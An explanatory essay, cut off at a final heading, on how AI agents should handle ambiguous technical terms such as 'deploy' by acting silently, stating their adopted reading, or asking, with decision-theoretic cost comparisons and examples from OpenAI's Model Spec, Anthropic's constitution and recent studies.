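# Stating how a technical term was read, so that the principal can object

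## What it means to state an adopted reading

An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and carries out instructions by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files, send messages or book flights. Its principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. Instructions are often underspecified, meaning that they leave open something the agent needs to know to act as the principal intended. Sometimes the gap is a single technical term that has two or more established meanings. Nothing in the sentence shows which one is meant, and the agent cannot act without choosing one. The meaning it acts on is the adopted reading. The agent can adopt a reading silently, ask before it acts, or act and state which reading it took, so that the principal can object if the reading is wrong.

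### One instruction, three courses

Suppose a software team has a staging environment, which is a test copy of its service that only the team can reach, and a production environment, which is the live service that customers use. A developer on the team writes to her agent, "Deploy the new version." Deploying a program means installing it somewhere and starting it, but she has not said where, and the agent has access to both environments.

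Suppose the agent installs the program on staging and replies, "Done, the new version is deployed." This is a silent reading. The reply is true, but the developer, who meant production, can't tell from it where the program went. She tells a customer that the fix is live and discovers the mistake when the customer complains.

To give notice, the agent replies, "I took 'deploy' to mean staging, so I'm installing the new version there now," and carries on without waiting. The developer can object by answering "No, production," and the agent then changes course. She doesn't need to reply if she meant staging.

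An agent that asks a clarifying question replies "Staging or production?" and installs nothing until she answers. If she has gone to lunch, it doesn't install the new version until she comes back.

The objection window is the time between the notice and the moment when an objection can no longer prevent the harm. In the example, the harm is the false message to the customer, so the window stays open until the developer sends it. If she had instead meant staging and the agent had taken her to mean production, the window might have lasted seconds, because once customers reach untested code, an objection can shorten the damage but not prevent it.

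Companies that build agents already provide for all of these courses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, warns that trivial questions waste the user's time and may be better "stated as an assumption that the user can correct". In its example, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to write back if they meant a different Rochester; a reply that only asks "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation. When a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", a name that three professional teams share, the approved reply asks which team they mean. Simply answering about the San Francisco baseball team is a violation unless earlier conversation shows that the user follows that team. The choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong reading would do compared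 with an interruption. These are targets, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says explicitly that the company does not claim its models already meet them perfectly.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2*, an application can give the agent a tool for sending the user a question while continuing work that does not depend on the answer. For example, the agent could write the release notes while it waits for the user to answer "staging" or "production". This is still a clarifying question, because the agent does not start the installation until the user answers.

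The principal also has to be able to see the notice. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, and sorted their responses to underspecified requests into "Unaware", "Assume" and "Ask". These labels roughly match silence, notice and question. However, the classification drew on the agent's reasoning record as well as its final answer, so an assumption that appeared only in the reasoning could count as "Assume". If the user never sees that reasoning, the agent has adopted its reading silently.

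### Why technical terms are a special case

Much ordinary language is vague but does little harm, because both sides can tell it is vague. When someone asks for a heading to be "a bit bigger", nobody thinks there is one correct number of pixels, and the person expects to look at the result and adjust it.

"Deploy" sounds exact, but teams use it for different operations. One developer's team deploys straight to production, while a colleague's team deploys to staging a dozen times a day and "releases" to customers on Thursdays. The word seems complete to both of them, so neither specifies the environment. The developer leaves out "to production" for the same reason that people leave out "with water" when they ask someone to fill the kettle. If an agent defaults to the other team's sense, nothing in her sentence shows that anything is missing.

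Even teams in the same trade can use a term differently. Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete the "stale" branches in a code repository, where a branch is a separate line of work on the same program. Some teams call a branch stale once its changes have been merged into the main program, while others call it stale once nobody has touched it for three months. An agent that uses the second definition would delete the unfinished work of an engineer who has been on leave for longer than that.

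Readings of a term differ more between trades. To a programmer, a regression is a fault in something that used to work, and "running the regressions" means repeating the old tests. To a statistician, it is an estimate of how one quantity varies with others. An insurer's analyst tells an agent to rerun the regression on the pricing model before Monday. The agent repeats the software tests and reports that they all passed, so on Monday the insurer quotes prices based on last year's estimates.

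Some people use a technical term in its everyday sense. In statistics, a difference is significant if one at least that large would be unlikely without a real effect. In everyday speech, "significant" means large or important. If a patient group asks for a list of a drug's significant side effects and the agent includes only the statistically significant ones, the list may include a slight rise in dry mouth but omit a rare liver failure that the trial was too small to establish.

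Conversely, people sometimes use a loose word because they don't know the expert term. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared the first and last wording of each question. In 176 pairs the last wording added information, and in 37% of those the added information included terminology. The figure can't be generalized to all users, because the sample was small and included only conversations in which the researcher had rephrased the question. But these researchers did sometimes find the right term only after seeing an answer. For their experiments, Wen and colleagues also blurred the terms in existing research questions. In a question about bleeding around the brain, they replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs", a class of anti-inflammatory drugs that includes ibuprofen, with "pain relievers". An agent could reasonably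 take that to include aspirin, which the original question had deliberately excluded.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tried to measure how much this sort of wording harms coding agents. They made three unclear versions of each of 750 clearly described programming problems. One left out the goal, one left out necessary constraints, and one replaced the technical terms with vague everyday words. In a side experiment, the language model GPT-4o wrote code from clear and unclear descriptions without asking any questions. It solved 89.02% of the problems with clarified descriptions, but only 10.37% with constraints missing, 9.76% with the goal missing and 6.71% with vague terms.

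Li and colleagues conclude that ambiguous terminology is the hardest of the three, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. The percentages are consistent with 17, 16 and 11 solved problems out of 164, the size of HumanEval, one of the two problem sets they drew on, so the ranking would rest on five or six problems. Their detailed results for eleven coding agents do not consistently put terminology last either. Some of the blurring was also severe. Their instructions for it offer "special number" as a substitute for "prime number", and no reader could recover the original from that. It is safer to conclude that blurring the terms hurt performance about as much as removing the goal. Even this conclusion applies only to loose wording, whereas "deploy" has two exact senses, and *ClarEval* contains no test designed around a word of that kind.

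Li and colleagues singled out "clean up", among other phrases. An agent may silently take it to mean `dropna`, a data-analysis command that by default deletes every row with a missing value. If wealthy respondents to a survey tended to skip the income question, the command would remove those who skipped it from the results for every other question too. OpenAI uses the same phrase in the *Model Spec* to illustrate a misunderstood task, in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

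### Messages that resemble a notice

Many messages that agents send look like notices but are not. A progress report such as "Installed build 412, all tests pass" describes only what the agent did. "Installed build 412 on staging" is better, since an attentive developer could spot the mistake, but it still does not show that the agent had to choose between two senses of "deploy". Li and colleagues class a similar reply, from the model CodeLlama-70B, as a silent assumption. Told to "organize" a list of items by their id, the model presented code that would sort the list "in ascending order", without marking this as a choice. (The choice may well have been right, since the original problem had simply called for the list to be sorted.)

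A request for approval concerns permission. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, another guide for developers, suggests that an agent get confirmation before it writes to outside systems, destroys something, buys something or materially widens the task. Any of these can come up even when the instruction is perfectly clear. Getting permission also doesn't settle what a term means. If an agent asks "Shall I deploy now?", the developer can answer "Yes" thinking of production when the agent is about to deploy to staging.

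One message can combine a notice with a request for approval. In a *Model Spec* example, the user tells the assistant to book a business trip to London. The approved reply lists the planned bookings and a $4,000 budget, includes the sentence "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", and then asks whether to go ahead. The sentence about flights is worded as a notice, but the assistant waits for an answer, so the user is approving a plan. If she doesn't reply, the assistant won't book the trip, whereas after a notice it would proceed.

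A warning about risk describes consequences, as in "Installing this during office hours will log everyone out." In another *Model Spec* example, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the assistant points out that both steps could be hard to undo and proposes archiving the promotional emails instead. The word "delete" is unambiguous here. The assistant is cautioning the user and offering a substitute.

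Stating an adopted reading also differs from admitting a departure from an unambiguous instruction, as when an agent tells a developer, "You said production, but the tests failed, so I put it on staging." If the agent instead wrote, "I took 'production' to mean staging", it would present disobedience as interpretation, and the developer might conclude that her wording was at fault.

Designers of spoken dialogue systems have long used a technique similar to the notice, called implicit confirmation. The system repeats what it understood while continuing the conversation, as in "What time do you want to fly to Boston?"

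### What a notice may do

A notice may allow the principal to correct the reading, inform people who come to the work later, and move responsibility for the reading onto the principal. It can do any one of these without the others.

Suppose the developer is talking to her agent by voice. The agent says it takes "deploy" to mean staging, she says "No, production", and the agent deploys the program to production. But the conversation leaves no written record, so a colleague who later finds a half-installed copy on staging has no way to learn how it got there. The developer is not responsible for the staging reading, because she rejected it.

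The opposite case follows from advice that OpenAI once gave to developers. A sample instruction in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* has the agent proceed on the most reasonable assumption without asking, and "document it for the user's reference after you finish acting". If the agent has meanwhile put untested code into production, this notice comes too late to prevent anything. It can still save hours for the engineer who investigates the failure next morning, because the log shows which sense of "deploy" the agent adopted. (In *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI recommends reversible assumptions, and has the agent stop to ask before irreversible or destructive actions.)

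Later readers matter even more when the product is a document. Wen and colleagues warn that a research agent given an underspecified request may answer a different question, often a broader one, and support the answer with sound citations. People in medicine or policy may then rely on findings that do not fit their case. A colleague who receives such a report second-hand never saw the original request, so a line at the top stating that "pain relievers" includes aspirin would help them even if the person who made the request skipped it.

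Stating a reading can shift some responsibility to the principal even when it fails to prevent a mistake. Suppose a developer asks an agent to deploy a fix, meaning to production, and the agent writes that it took "deploy" to mean staging. The developer is busy, reads the message and replies "thanks", so customers have the old fault all weekend. Her manager will probably hold her responsible for much of that, because she knew the reading and accepted it. If the same sentence had been only in a log file that she had no reason to open, the manager could still have traced the mistake on Monday, but would have had much less reason to blame her.

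## Choosing between silence, a notice and a question

Silence has no downside when the agent has read the term correctly. A notice is a small burden every time, and a question is usually a larger one because the agent has to wait for the answer. An agent that has noticed two meanings of "deploy" can use ordinary decision theory to choose between the three. For each option, it estimates the possible losses, multiplies each by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the lowest total.

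### The expected cost of each course

The comparison needs six quantities, with all losses measured in the same unit, here minutes of people's time. The figures are made up, but they would fit the case of the developer who meant production and whose agent chose staging.

- q is the chance that the adopted reading is wrong. Let it be 0.1, so that the agent picks the wrong environment one time in ten.
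- L is the loss if the error comes to light late. Let it be 600 minutes, spent on calming the customer, finding out what happened and installing the fix in a hurry.
- r is the loss if the developer objects in time. Let it be 10 minutes, for stopping the installation and starting again in the right place.
- d is the correction rate, the share of wrong readings, among those notified, to which the principal objects in time.
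- n is the cost of giving and reading a notice. Let it be half a minute.
- k is the cost of a question. Let it be 30 minutes: two for reading and answering it, and 28 for the delay before the developer sees it.

Silence costs L when the reading is wrong and nothing when it is right, so its average cost is qL, or 60 minutes.

A notice costs n whether or not the reading is right. If the reading is wrong, there are two possibilities. The developer objects in time, with probability d, and loses r. Or she doesn't, with probability 1 − d, and loses L. The average cost is therefore

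n + q(dr + (1 − d)L).

A question costs k. Nothing needs adding for wrong readings, on the assumption that the answer settles the meaning before the agent acts.

A notice beats silence when

n + q(dr + (1 − d)L) < qL.

Multiplying out the left side gives n + qdr + qL − qdL. The term qL now appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

n < qd(L − r).

Here L − r is what a timely objection saves, and qd is the chance that the reading is wrong and the developer objects in time. A notice is worth giving when it saves more on average than the burden it adds. With the figures above, this is true when d exceeds 0.5/59, or about 0.8%, so notices are worth giving even if the developer overlooks 99 of every 100 wrong readings.

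A question is a tougher competitor. The table adds up the minutes for 100 instructions, ten of which the agent misreads.

| Course | Notices or questions | Errors caught in time | Errors found late | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 10 × 600 | 6,000 | 60 |
| Notice, d = 0.8 | 50 | 8 × 10 | 2 × 600 | 1,330 | 13.3 |
| Notice, d = 0.3 | 50 | 3 × 10 | 7 × 600 | 4,280 | 42.8 |
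| Question | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 30 |

A notice has less than half the expected loss of a question if the developer catches eight wrong readings in ten, but a greater expected loss if she catches only three. The two are equal when 60.5 − 59d = 30, where d is the share of wrong readings she catches, which gives a d of about 0.52. An agent can't tell whether its principal is above or below that point by thinking harder about the word "deploy", so someone has to measure how often people object.

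### Thresholds for asking

The same formulas show how sure an agent has to be of its reading. With d at 0.8, silence loses the least time on average only if q is below about 0.1%. A notice is best from there up to about 23%, and a question is best above that. With d at 0.3, the range for notices shrinks to between roughly 0.3% and 7%. In both cases, silence requires near certainty, as long as an uncorrected mistake wastes ten hours and a notice takes half a minute.

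Eric Horvitz worked out thresholds of this kind in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the next step. His program LookOut read the user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling an appointment. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut started scheduling, and if it was in between, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. Horvitz derived the thresholds from the value of acting and of not acting, both when the user wants help and when the user doesn't.

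LookOut had to guess whether the user wanted anything, so doing nothing was often the right choice. The developer's agent has an explicit instruction and is unsure only what it means. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000), by Tim Paek and Horvitz, comes closer to this situation by treating a spoken conversation as a series of decisions. A system may be unsure whether it heard the words correctly or what the speaker wanted, and it has to decide whether that doubt justifies another question. Adding a correction rate to this kind of analysis makes a notice an option between acting silently and asking.

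### Acts that nobody can undo

Now suppose that an objection saves nothing, because the harm is complete by the time the developer can reply. Then r = L, the correction rate drops out of the formula, and a notice costs n + qL. That is 60.5 minutes, half a minute more than silence. Even if the developer reads every notice at once, the notice prevents nothing. (It may still help the engineer who investigates next morning, a benefit that these formulas leave out.)

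The choice is then between silence and a question, and the agent should ask whenever k is less than qL. With k at 30 minutes and L at 600, it should ask if it sees more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the act could destroy a customer database that would take 6,000 minutes to rebuild, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

Many acts are only partly reversible. If stopping a bad installation halfway still wasted 300 minutes, using a notice would lose 30.5 minutes on average even if the developer caught every error, so the agent should ask her. In general, a notice can be better than a question only if n + qr is less than k, however attentive the principal is.

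An agent can also be justified in adopting the less likely reading if acting on it is easier to reverse. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the developer means production at 60%. If it wrongly installs the program on staging, the loss is 120 minutes if she finds out late and 10 if she objects in time. If it wrongly installs the program on production, customers reach untested code and the loss is 600 minutes whether or not she objects in time. With d at 0.8, installing on staging with a notice has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.6 × (8 + 24), or 19.7 minutes. The expected loss is 240.5 minutes for installing on production with a notice and 30 minutes for asking. The agent should therefore install on staging and tell her so, although it thinks she probably meant production.

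### Where the comparison breaks down

The agent has to estimate q, and it is especially likely to misjudge it for technical terms, because they sound exact. Moderate errors do limited damage if the agent gives notice. If q is really 0.1 and the agent puts it at 0.01, it gives a notice, which is still the best choice when d is 0.8. When d is 0.3, it should have asked, and the developer loses an extra 13 minutes on average. An agent that never notices the second meaning does much worse, because it in effect puts q at zero and acts silently, and she loses 60 minutes on average. Making notices or questions take less time won't help, because this agent never gets as far as comparing them.

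Overestimating q also wastes time. If q is 0.01 but the agent estimates 0.3, it asks and loses 30 minutes, when a notice would have lost less than two at d = 0.8. A developer who gets several such questions a day will probably tell the agent to stop asking.

The figures for d and k also depend on somebody being there to reply. If the developer has gone home and the harm will happen overnight, d is zero and a notice is no better than silence. A question could then mean waiting fifteen hours for an answer. That delay doesn't matter if nobody needs the new version before morning, but it matters a great deal if customers can't log in until the fix is live. In the first case, the agent can prepare everything up to the installation and leave its question for the morning.

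Sometimes nobody will be there to answer a question. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* gives the example of a developer who asks for some Python code to be translated into JavaScript and wants only valid code in return. JavaScript can run in a web browser or, through Node.js, on a server, and the developer hasn't specified which. OpenAI counts asking about this as a violation, because the output may go to another program, which would then receive an English sentence instead of code. The approved reply states the choice of Node.js in a comment at the top of the code, where a programmer can find it later and where it doesn't stop the code from running.

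People also object to correct readings, perhaps because they read the notice in a hurry or because their own team uses the word differently from the team that gave the instruction. Suppose they object to one correct reading in twenty. If the agent checks before changing course, and the exchange takes ten minutes, these objections add 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 minutes, or less than half a minute, to the expected time lost with a notice. If the agent instead obeys at once, puts the program in the wrong place, and nobody finds out until late, they add 0.9 × 0.05 × 600, or 27 minutes. At d = 0.8, that raises the expected time lost with a notice from 13.3 minutes to 40.3, which is more than with a question.

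Questions have a similar weakness, because the developer may answer "Staging or production?" with "the usual one" or just "yes". If one answer in five is unusable and the agent then goes ahead on its original reading, the average time lost is 30 + 0.2 × 60, or 42 minutes, about the same as for a notice at d = 0.3. If the agent instead keeps asking until it gets a usable answer, the average is 37.5 minutes. An automatic "yes" doesn't settle the question either, and the agent waits nearly as long for it as for a considered one. OpenAI warned in 2025 that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything.

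Finally, the formulas treat each reading separately, although in a long task many notices may compete for the same person's attention.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's published rules follow much the same reasoning, without numbers. The 2025 *Model Spec* weighs harm against interruption, which is roughly a comparison of qL with k. OpenAI also urged caution where a misunderstanding could have irreversible consequences, giving as examples a financial transaction and a text for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's guidance for gray areas as rubrics that aid consistent choices "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule".

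In the Rochester example, a user who wanted colleges in Minnesota sees "New York" in the first line and can write back at once, so d is close to 1 and r is a few seconds. A question would delay every user to help the few who meant Rochester, Minnesota.

The "giants" example fits less well. Three teams share the name, so a guess made without context has a much higher q. But the reply that OpenAI rejects names the San Francisco Giants, and a football fan would notice the mistake about as quickly as the user in Rochester would. If we compare only the trouble each option causes, it is hard to see why the agent shouldn't name its guess and invite a correction here too. The rejected reply doesn't invite one. OpenAI may also think that a long list of the wrong players wastes more of the user's time than a short question does.

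OpenAI also told the assistant to fill gaps from context or trusted sources first, and to ask only if it was still uncertain. For example, the agent might read the team's installation script and find that nearly every recent "deploy" went to staging, which would cut q from 0.1 to 0.02. The expected loss from a notice would then be about 9 minutes even at d = 0.3, compared with 30 for a question. If reading the script takes less than 21 minutes, the agent should do that before interrupting anyone.

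These rules had different levels of authority. The rule on assumptions and questions was a guideline, the weakest kind, which developers and users could override even implicitly. The rule on controlling side effects was a root rule, which neither could override. This difference made some sense, because a developer is in a good position to judge how disruptive an interruption is in her own product, but she may not be the one who suffers if an agent deletes something by mistake.

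OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* at least three times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 December 2025 mainly added principles for users under 18. The update of 18 August 2026 is listed as including clearer advice on false premises and a new section on capabilities and limits, among other changes. None of the listed items concerns assumptions or clarifying questions, but the notes also mention "a few other small changes", so the wording may still have changed.

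The revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values. CNA, in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, reported that OpenAI wants its models to understand what people intend and value, rather than simply follow instructions literally. At least one example still includes a correctable assumption, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A user wants help comparing job offers, and the model remembers that they once mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may use that preference as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. Memory lowers q, but not to zero, because the user may want something else from this job.

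In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the updated spec as now telling a model to cover every meaning of an ambiguous question if it can. This can be a good alternative to silence, a notice or a question when the meanings don't conflict. The agent told to rerun "the regression" before Monday could have both repeated the software tests and re-estimated the pricing model. It doesn't work for "deploy", since installing the program in both environments would put untested code in front of customers. Mowshowitz also regrets that the rule on side effects has dropped from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it.

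### Advice to developers

OpenAI's advice to developers on writing instructions for these models changed considerably between 2025 and 2026. The sample instruction in the *GPT-5 prompting guide* told the agent to document its assumptions afterwards rather than confirm them first, because it "can always adjust later". If so, L is hardly bigger than r, and an error does little harm whenever it is found. This may be true for a draft or code that nobody has run, but it is false for a payment or a deleted file.

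OpenAI knew this, because the same guide recommends a different threshold for each tool. A shopping agent should need much less uncertainty to ask about a payment than about a search, and a coding agent should ask more readily about deleting a file than about searching for text. The formulas give the same ordering. Leaving notices aside, an agent should ask when q exceeds k/L. If a question takes 30 minutes, no amount of doubt justifies asking about a search that would waste one minute if mistaken, but any doubt above 5% justifies asking about a payment that would take 600 minutes to sort out. A developer who copied only the sample instruction would lose the separate thresholds.

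The guide also describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, adapted GPT-5. Cursor found that the model sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or next steps, which slowed down longer tasks. So it told the model to "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan", and to make the changes and let the user accept or reject them. This is reasonable because Cursor's editor displays the changes as proposals, which keeps r small. But the user sees code, which may not reveal how the agent read the instruction. Suppose a manager asks for "stale" customer accounts to be hidden, meaning closed accounts, and the agent writes a line that filters out accounts older than 90 days. That line would look sensible to a reviewer who didn't know what the manager meant. Without a stated reading, the chance to reject a change may have little effect on d.

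In its 2026 guide *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI tells developers to specify when an important ambiguity should trigger a question. It also warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe and expected actions. So how often a developer repeats an instruction can change how readily the model asks, even when the consequences of an error stay the same. The guide's sample policy lets the model make local changes within the scope of the request without asking, but it doesn't tell the model to state what it assumed.

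According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable of the two models it covers, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For longer tasks, OpenAI suggests giving the model more autonomy. Two of the guide's sample instructions tell the model to state or flag its assumptions, which OpenAI wants to be reversible. Apart from irreversible or destructive actions, the guide gives only three reasons for stopping to clarify: a significant change in the scope of the task, a concrete obstacle, or a decision that the user needs to make.

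This is much closer to what the formulas recommend than the 2025 instruction is. The agent gives notice when r is small and asks when r is close to L. But neither sample specifies when the agent should state its assumptions. An agent could comply by listing them at the end, after the objection window has closed, and the correction rate would then be zero.

The same OpenAI guide describes a tool for asking questions while other work continues, which can make a question better than a notice. Of the 30 minutes that a question takes in the example, 28 are delay. If the agent can fill 20 of those with useful work, such as writing the release notes, k falls to 10. A question then loses less time on average than a notice even if the developer catches eight wrong readings in ten. A notice is better only if she catches more than about 86% of them. An agent whose whole task is the installation has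 no other work to do, so it still has to wait.

Anthropic gives its Claude models similar advice in its constitution, a document published in January 2026 on how Claude should think and behave. The constitution says that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to lose less time, such as finding a way to put the question to someone or making its choices clear and reversible, and should keep working in the meantime. It should be especially careful with destructive actions, and a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. In the terms used here, Claude should reduce k or r while it can, and ask when r is about to equal L.

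There is little public evidence on whether agents follow such advice. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested several of OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts that cover the text-only parts of the *Model Spec*. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, although GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers. The public prompts don't yet cover agentic settings, which OpenAI tests internally, so these scores can't show whether an agent with access to a live service would ask before installing anything on it.

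## What the notice must say and when it must come

An agent can give notice and still leave its principal unable to object. The wording may not make clear which meaning the agent chose, or she may read the notice after the harm is done.

### Why "deployed as requested" doesn't help

Suppose the agent finishes its work and writes "I deployed it." The developer meant production, and before reading the message she was 95% sure that the agent would install the new version there. The agent would have written the same words after installing it on staging, so they give her no reason to change her mind. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

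odds after = odds before × P(message if production) / P(message if staging).

Her odds on production were 19 to 1. The two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and her odds don't change. But an agent would hardly ever write "Installed on staging" after installing on production. If it did so one time in a thousand, her odds on production would fall to about 1 to 50.

"Deployed as requested" is no better than "I deployed it", because an agent that misread the instruction would still think it had done what the principal requested. It may even be worse, because "as requested" suggests that the agent compared the result with what she wanted, when it could only compare it with its own reading. She may then check the result less carefully than if the agent had just written "Done".

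### The parts of a notice

A full notice gives the term, the adopted reading, the main reading the agent rejected, the practical consequences of the adopted reading, the evidence for the choice, and a way to object. We can improve the notice "I deployed it" by adding these one at a time.

If the developer reads "I deployed it to staging," she learns where the program went. But nothing suggests to her that her own word was open to interpretation, and she may suppose that staging is just a stop on the way to production.

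An agent might tell its principal, "I took 'deploy' to mean a staging deployment." Quoting the term shows her that the agent had to interpret it, but the explanation repeats the word in doubt. If her team's staging deployments normally go live an hour later, she'll expect this one to do the same. "I took 'deploy' to mean installing the new version on staging" is better because "installing" describes the operation without relying on the disputed word.

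Reusing the term is most harmful when the two sides understand it differently. The patient group that asked for a drug's significant side effects would learn nothing from "I included all the significant ones". If the notice read "I included the side effects that patients on the drug had more often than chance would easily explain", the group could see that seriousness was not a criterion, and object.

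The words "and not on production" tell the developer which reading the agent rejected, so she doesn't have to think of it herself. Naming the rejected reading helps the insurer's analyst too. If he reads only "I reran the old software tests", he may assume the agent did this as a precaution before re-estimating the pricing model. If a term has several other meanings, the agent should name only the one the principal is most likely to have had in mind, since a full list takes longer to read.

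The clause "so customers still have the old version" directly contradicts what she was about to tell a customer, that the fix was live. Even a manager who has never heard of staging could object to it.

The words "where the last twenty versions went" give the agent's evidence for its reading. The developer may know something about this evidence that the agent doesn't, for example that a colleague installed all twenty while testing. The evidence has to be something she can check, such as a log or a file, and not just a statement like "This seemed the most likely meaning."

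**"Reply 'production' by 14:30."** She now knows that one word is enough and how long she has.

The whole notice can fit in two sentences: "I took 'deploy' to mean installing the new version on staging, where the last twenty versions went, not on production, so customers still have the old one. If you reply 'production' by 14:30, I'll install it there instead."

Few notices need all of this. A developer who is already chatting with the agent doesn't need to be told how to object. If there is room for only one short sentence, the best choice is probably "I'm installing this on staging only, so customers will keep the old version", because she can compare the consequence with what she wanted. But a colleague reading the log next month would also need the quoted term to see that the instruction was ambiguous.

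OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* proposes a more formal record of the limits that an agent and its user agree on before a longer task. The record has fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and constraints on tools, plus a free-text field for additional details. None of these is specifically for the meaning of a word. An agent could use only the permitted installation tool, finish on time and under budget, and still install the program in the wrong environment, unless someone had excluded that environment. The free-text field would be a natural place to state how the agent read a term.

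### Asserting a reading or slipping it in as background

Compare two messages that both contain the word "staging":

- "I took 'deploy' to mean staging."
- "The staging deployment you asked for finished at 14:05."

The developer can reject the reading by answering "No" to the first message, but a "No" to the second would seem to deny that the deployment finished. To object to the reading, she has to interrupt with something like "Wait, I never asked for staging." This is because the second message presupposes that she asked for staging, meaning it takes this for granted instead of asserting it. The presupposition remains even if the agent asks, "Did the staging deployment you asked for finish?"

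In *Assertion* (1978), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker treated an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which is the information that participants in a conversation take for granted and take each other to take for granted. The proposal takes effect unless somebody rejects it. An agent that writes "I took 'deploy' to mean staging" is making such a proposal, and the developer can see what she would be accepting and can refuse.

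A presupposition ought to be in the common ground already, but conversation usually carries on even when it isn't. David Lewis explained why in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines which moves are correct. A batter who walks to first base after three bad pitches instead of four has broken the rules, and his walking doesn't change the count. In conversation, the score does adjust to make the move correct, which Lewis called accommodation. If someone says "Sorry I'm late, my car broke down" to a person who didn't know that he had a car, the listener normally accepts that he has one.

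Accommodation saves a lot of time, because the speaker doesn't have to establish first that the car exists. But it works against the developer when she reads that "the staging deployment you asked for" has finished. The easiest way for her to make sense of the message is to accept that she asked for staging, perhaps by supposing that her team's instructions specified it, and move on to the news that the deployment finished at 14:05.

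Lewis allowed that accommodation fails if somebody objects. A developer who meant staging would probably be alarmed by "the production deployment you asked for" and object at once, however the agent had phrased it. The danger is greater when the presupposition is only slightly odd. Lewis and Stalnaker were writing about how conversation works, and neither measured how often people object to presupposed or asserted readings. Their account gives good reason to expect more objections to asserted readings, but it doesn't give a value for d, the correction rate.

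An agent can easily hide its reading of a term without meaning to. When it reports progress, it naturally treats its earlier choices as settled, so "After cleaning up the stale branches, I renamed the main one" mentions the deletion of an engineer's unfinished work only as background to a rename. The agent should therefore state its reading in a main clause of its own before it uses the term in that sense.

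### Four times to give notice

The table shows what a timely objection can still save. In the middle column, the developer meant production and the agent chose staging; the right-hand column covers the reverse mistake.

| When the agent gives notice | Wrongly chose staging | Wrongly chose production |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting, followed by a pause | The false message to the customer, and the wasted installation if she replies during the pause | All the harm, if she replies during the pause |
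| Before acting, without a pause | The false message to the customer | Only what she can stop in the seconds before customers reach the code |
| During reversible preparatory work | The false message, and the wasted installation if she replies before the work ends | All the harm, if she replies before the work ends |
| In the final report | The false message, if she reads the report before writing to the customer | None of the harm so far, though she can cut it short |

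A notice followed by a pause is still a notice and not a question, because the agent goes ahead if nobody replies. How much the pause helps depends on how often the principal checks her messages. Suppose the developer checks every twenty minutes and the notice arrives at a random moment between checks. She'll see it in time one time in forty if the pause is thirty seconds, half the time if it is ten minutes, and every time if it is twenty minutes. If she objects to nine in ten of the wrong readings she sees, and the harm is complete as soon as the agent acts, then d is about 2%, 45% and 90% for the three pauses.

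Longer pauses also delay the work when the reading is right. With the earlier figures (a 10% chance of error, 600 minutes lost if she finds out late and 10 if she objects in time), the thirty-second pause loses 59.7 minutes on average, barely less than the 60 lost if the agent says nothing. The twenty-minute pause loses 27.4. Asking this developer would lose only about 12 minutes, ten for the average wait and two for reading and answering, because the agent can start as soon as she answers. After a notice, it has to wait through the whole pause, since she has no reason to reply to a correct reading. A long pause therefore makes sense mainly when she may not answer at all, or when she can end it early with a button.

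If the agent has preparatory work to do before it touches either environment, such as building the program, running the tests and backing up the live database, it can give notice at the start, and she has the same twenty minutes without anyone waiting. The average loss then falls to 7.4 minutes. A question sent at the same moment would lose only the two minutes it takes her to read and answer it, as long as she answers before the work is finished. If the last step is irreversible, the agent can give notice at the start and ask only if it reaches that step without hearing from her.

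The agent often has some control over the order of its steps. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* recommends backing up data and doing trial runs before an irreversible action, so that the agent can recover if the plan fails. These precautions take time, which the principal can use to object if the agent has already given notice.

If no pause or preparatory work separates the notice from the act, the principal can stop the act only while it is running. A developer may well stop an installation that runs for half an hour, but she cannot stop a deletion that takes a second.

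Telling an agent to document its assumptions "after you finish acting" doesn't prevent the production mistake, because a notice in the final report comes too late. Such a notice can still be early enough when the harm comes later than the act. For example, the insurer's analyst needs the pricing model by Monday. If the agent reports on Friday morning that it took "the regression" to mean the old software tests, the analyst has lost only the time the tests took, and he can have the prices re-estimated before anyone quotes them.

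### Products that give the user time to object

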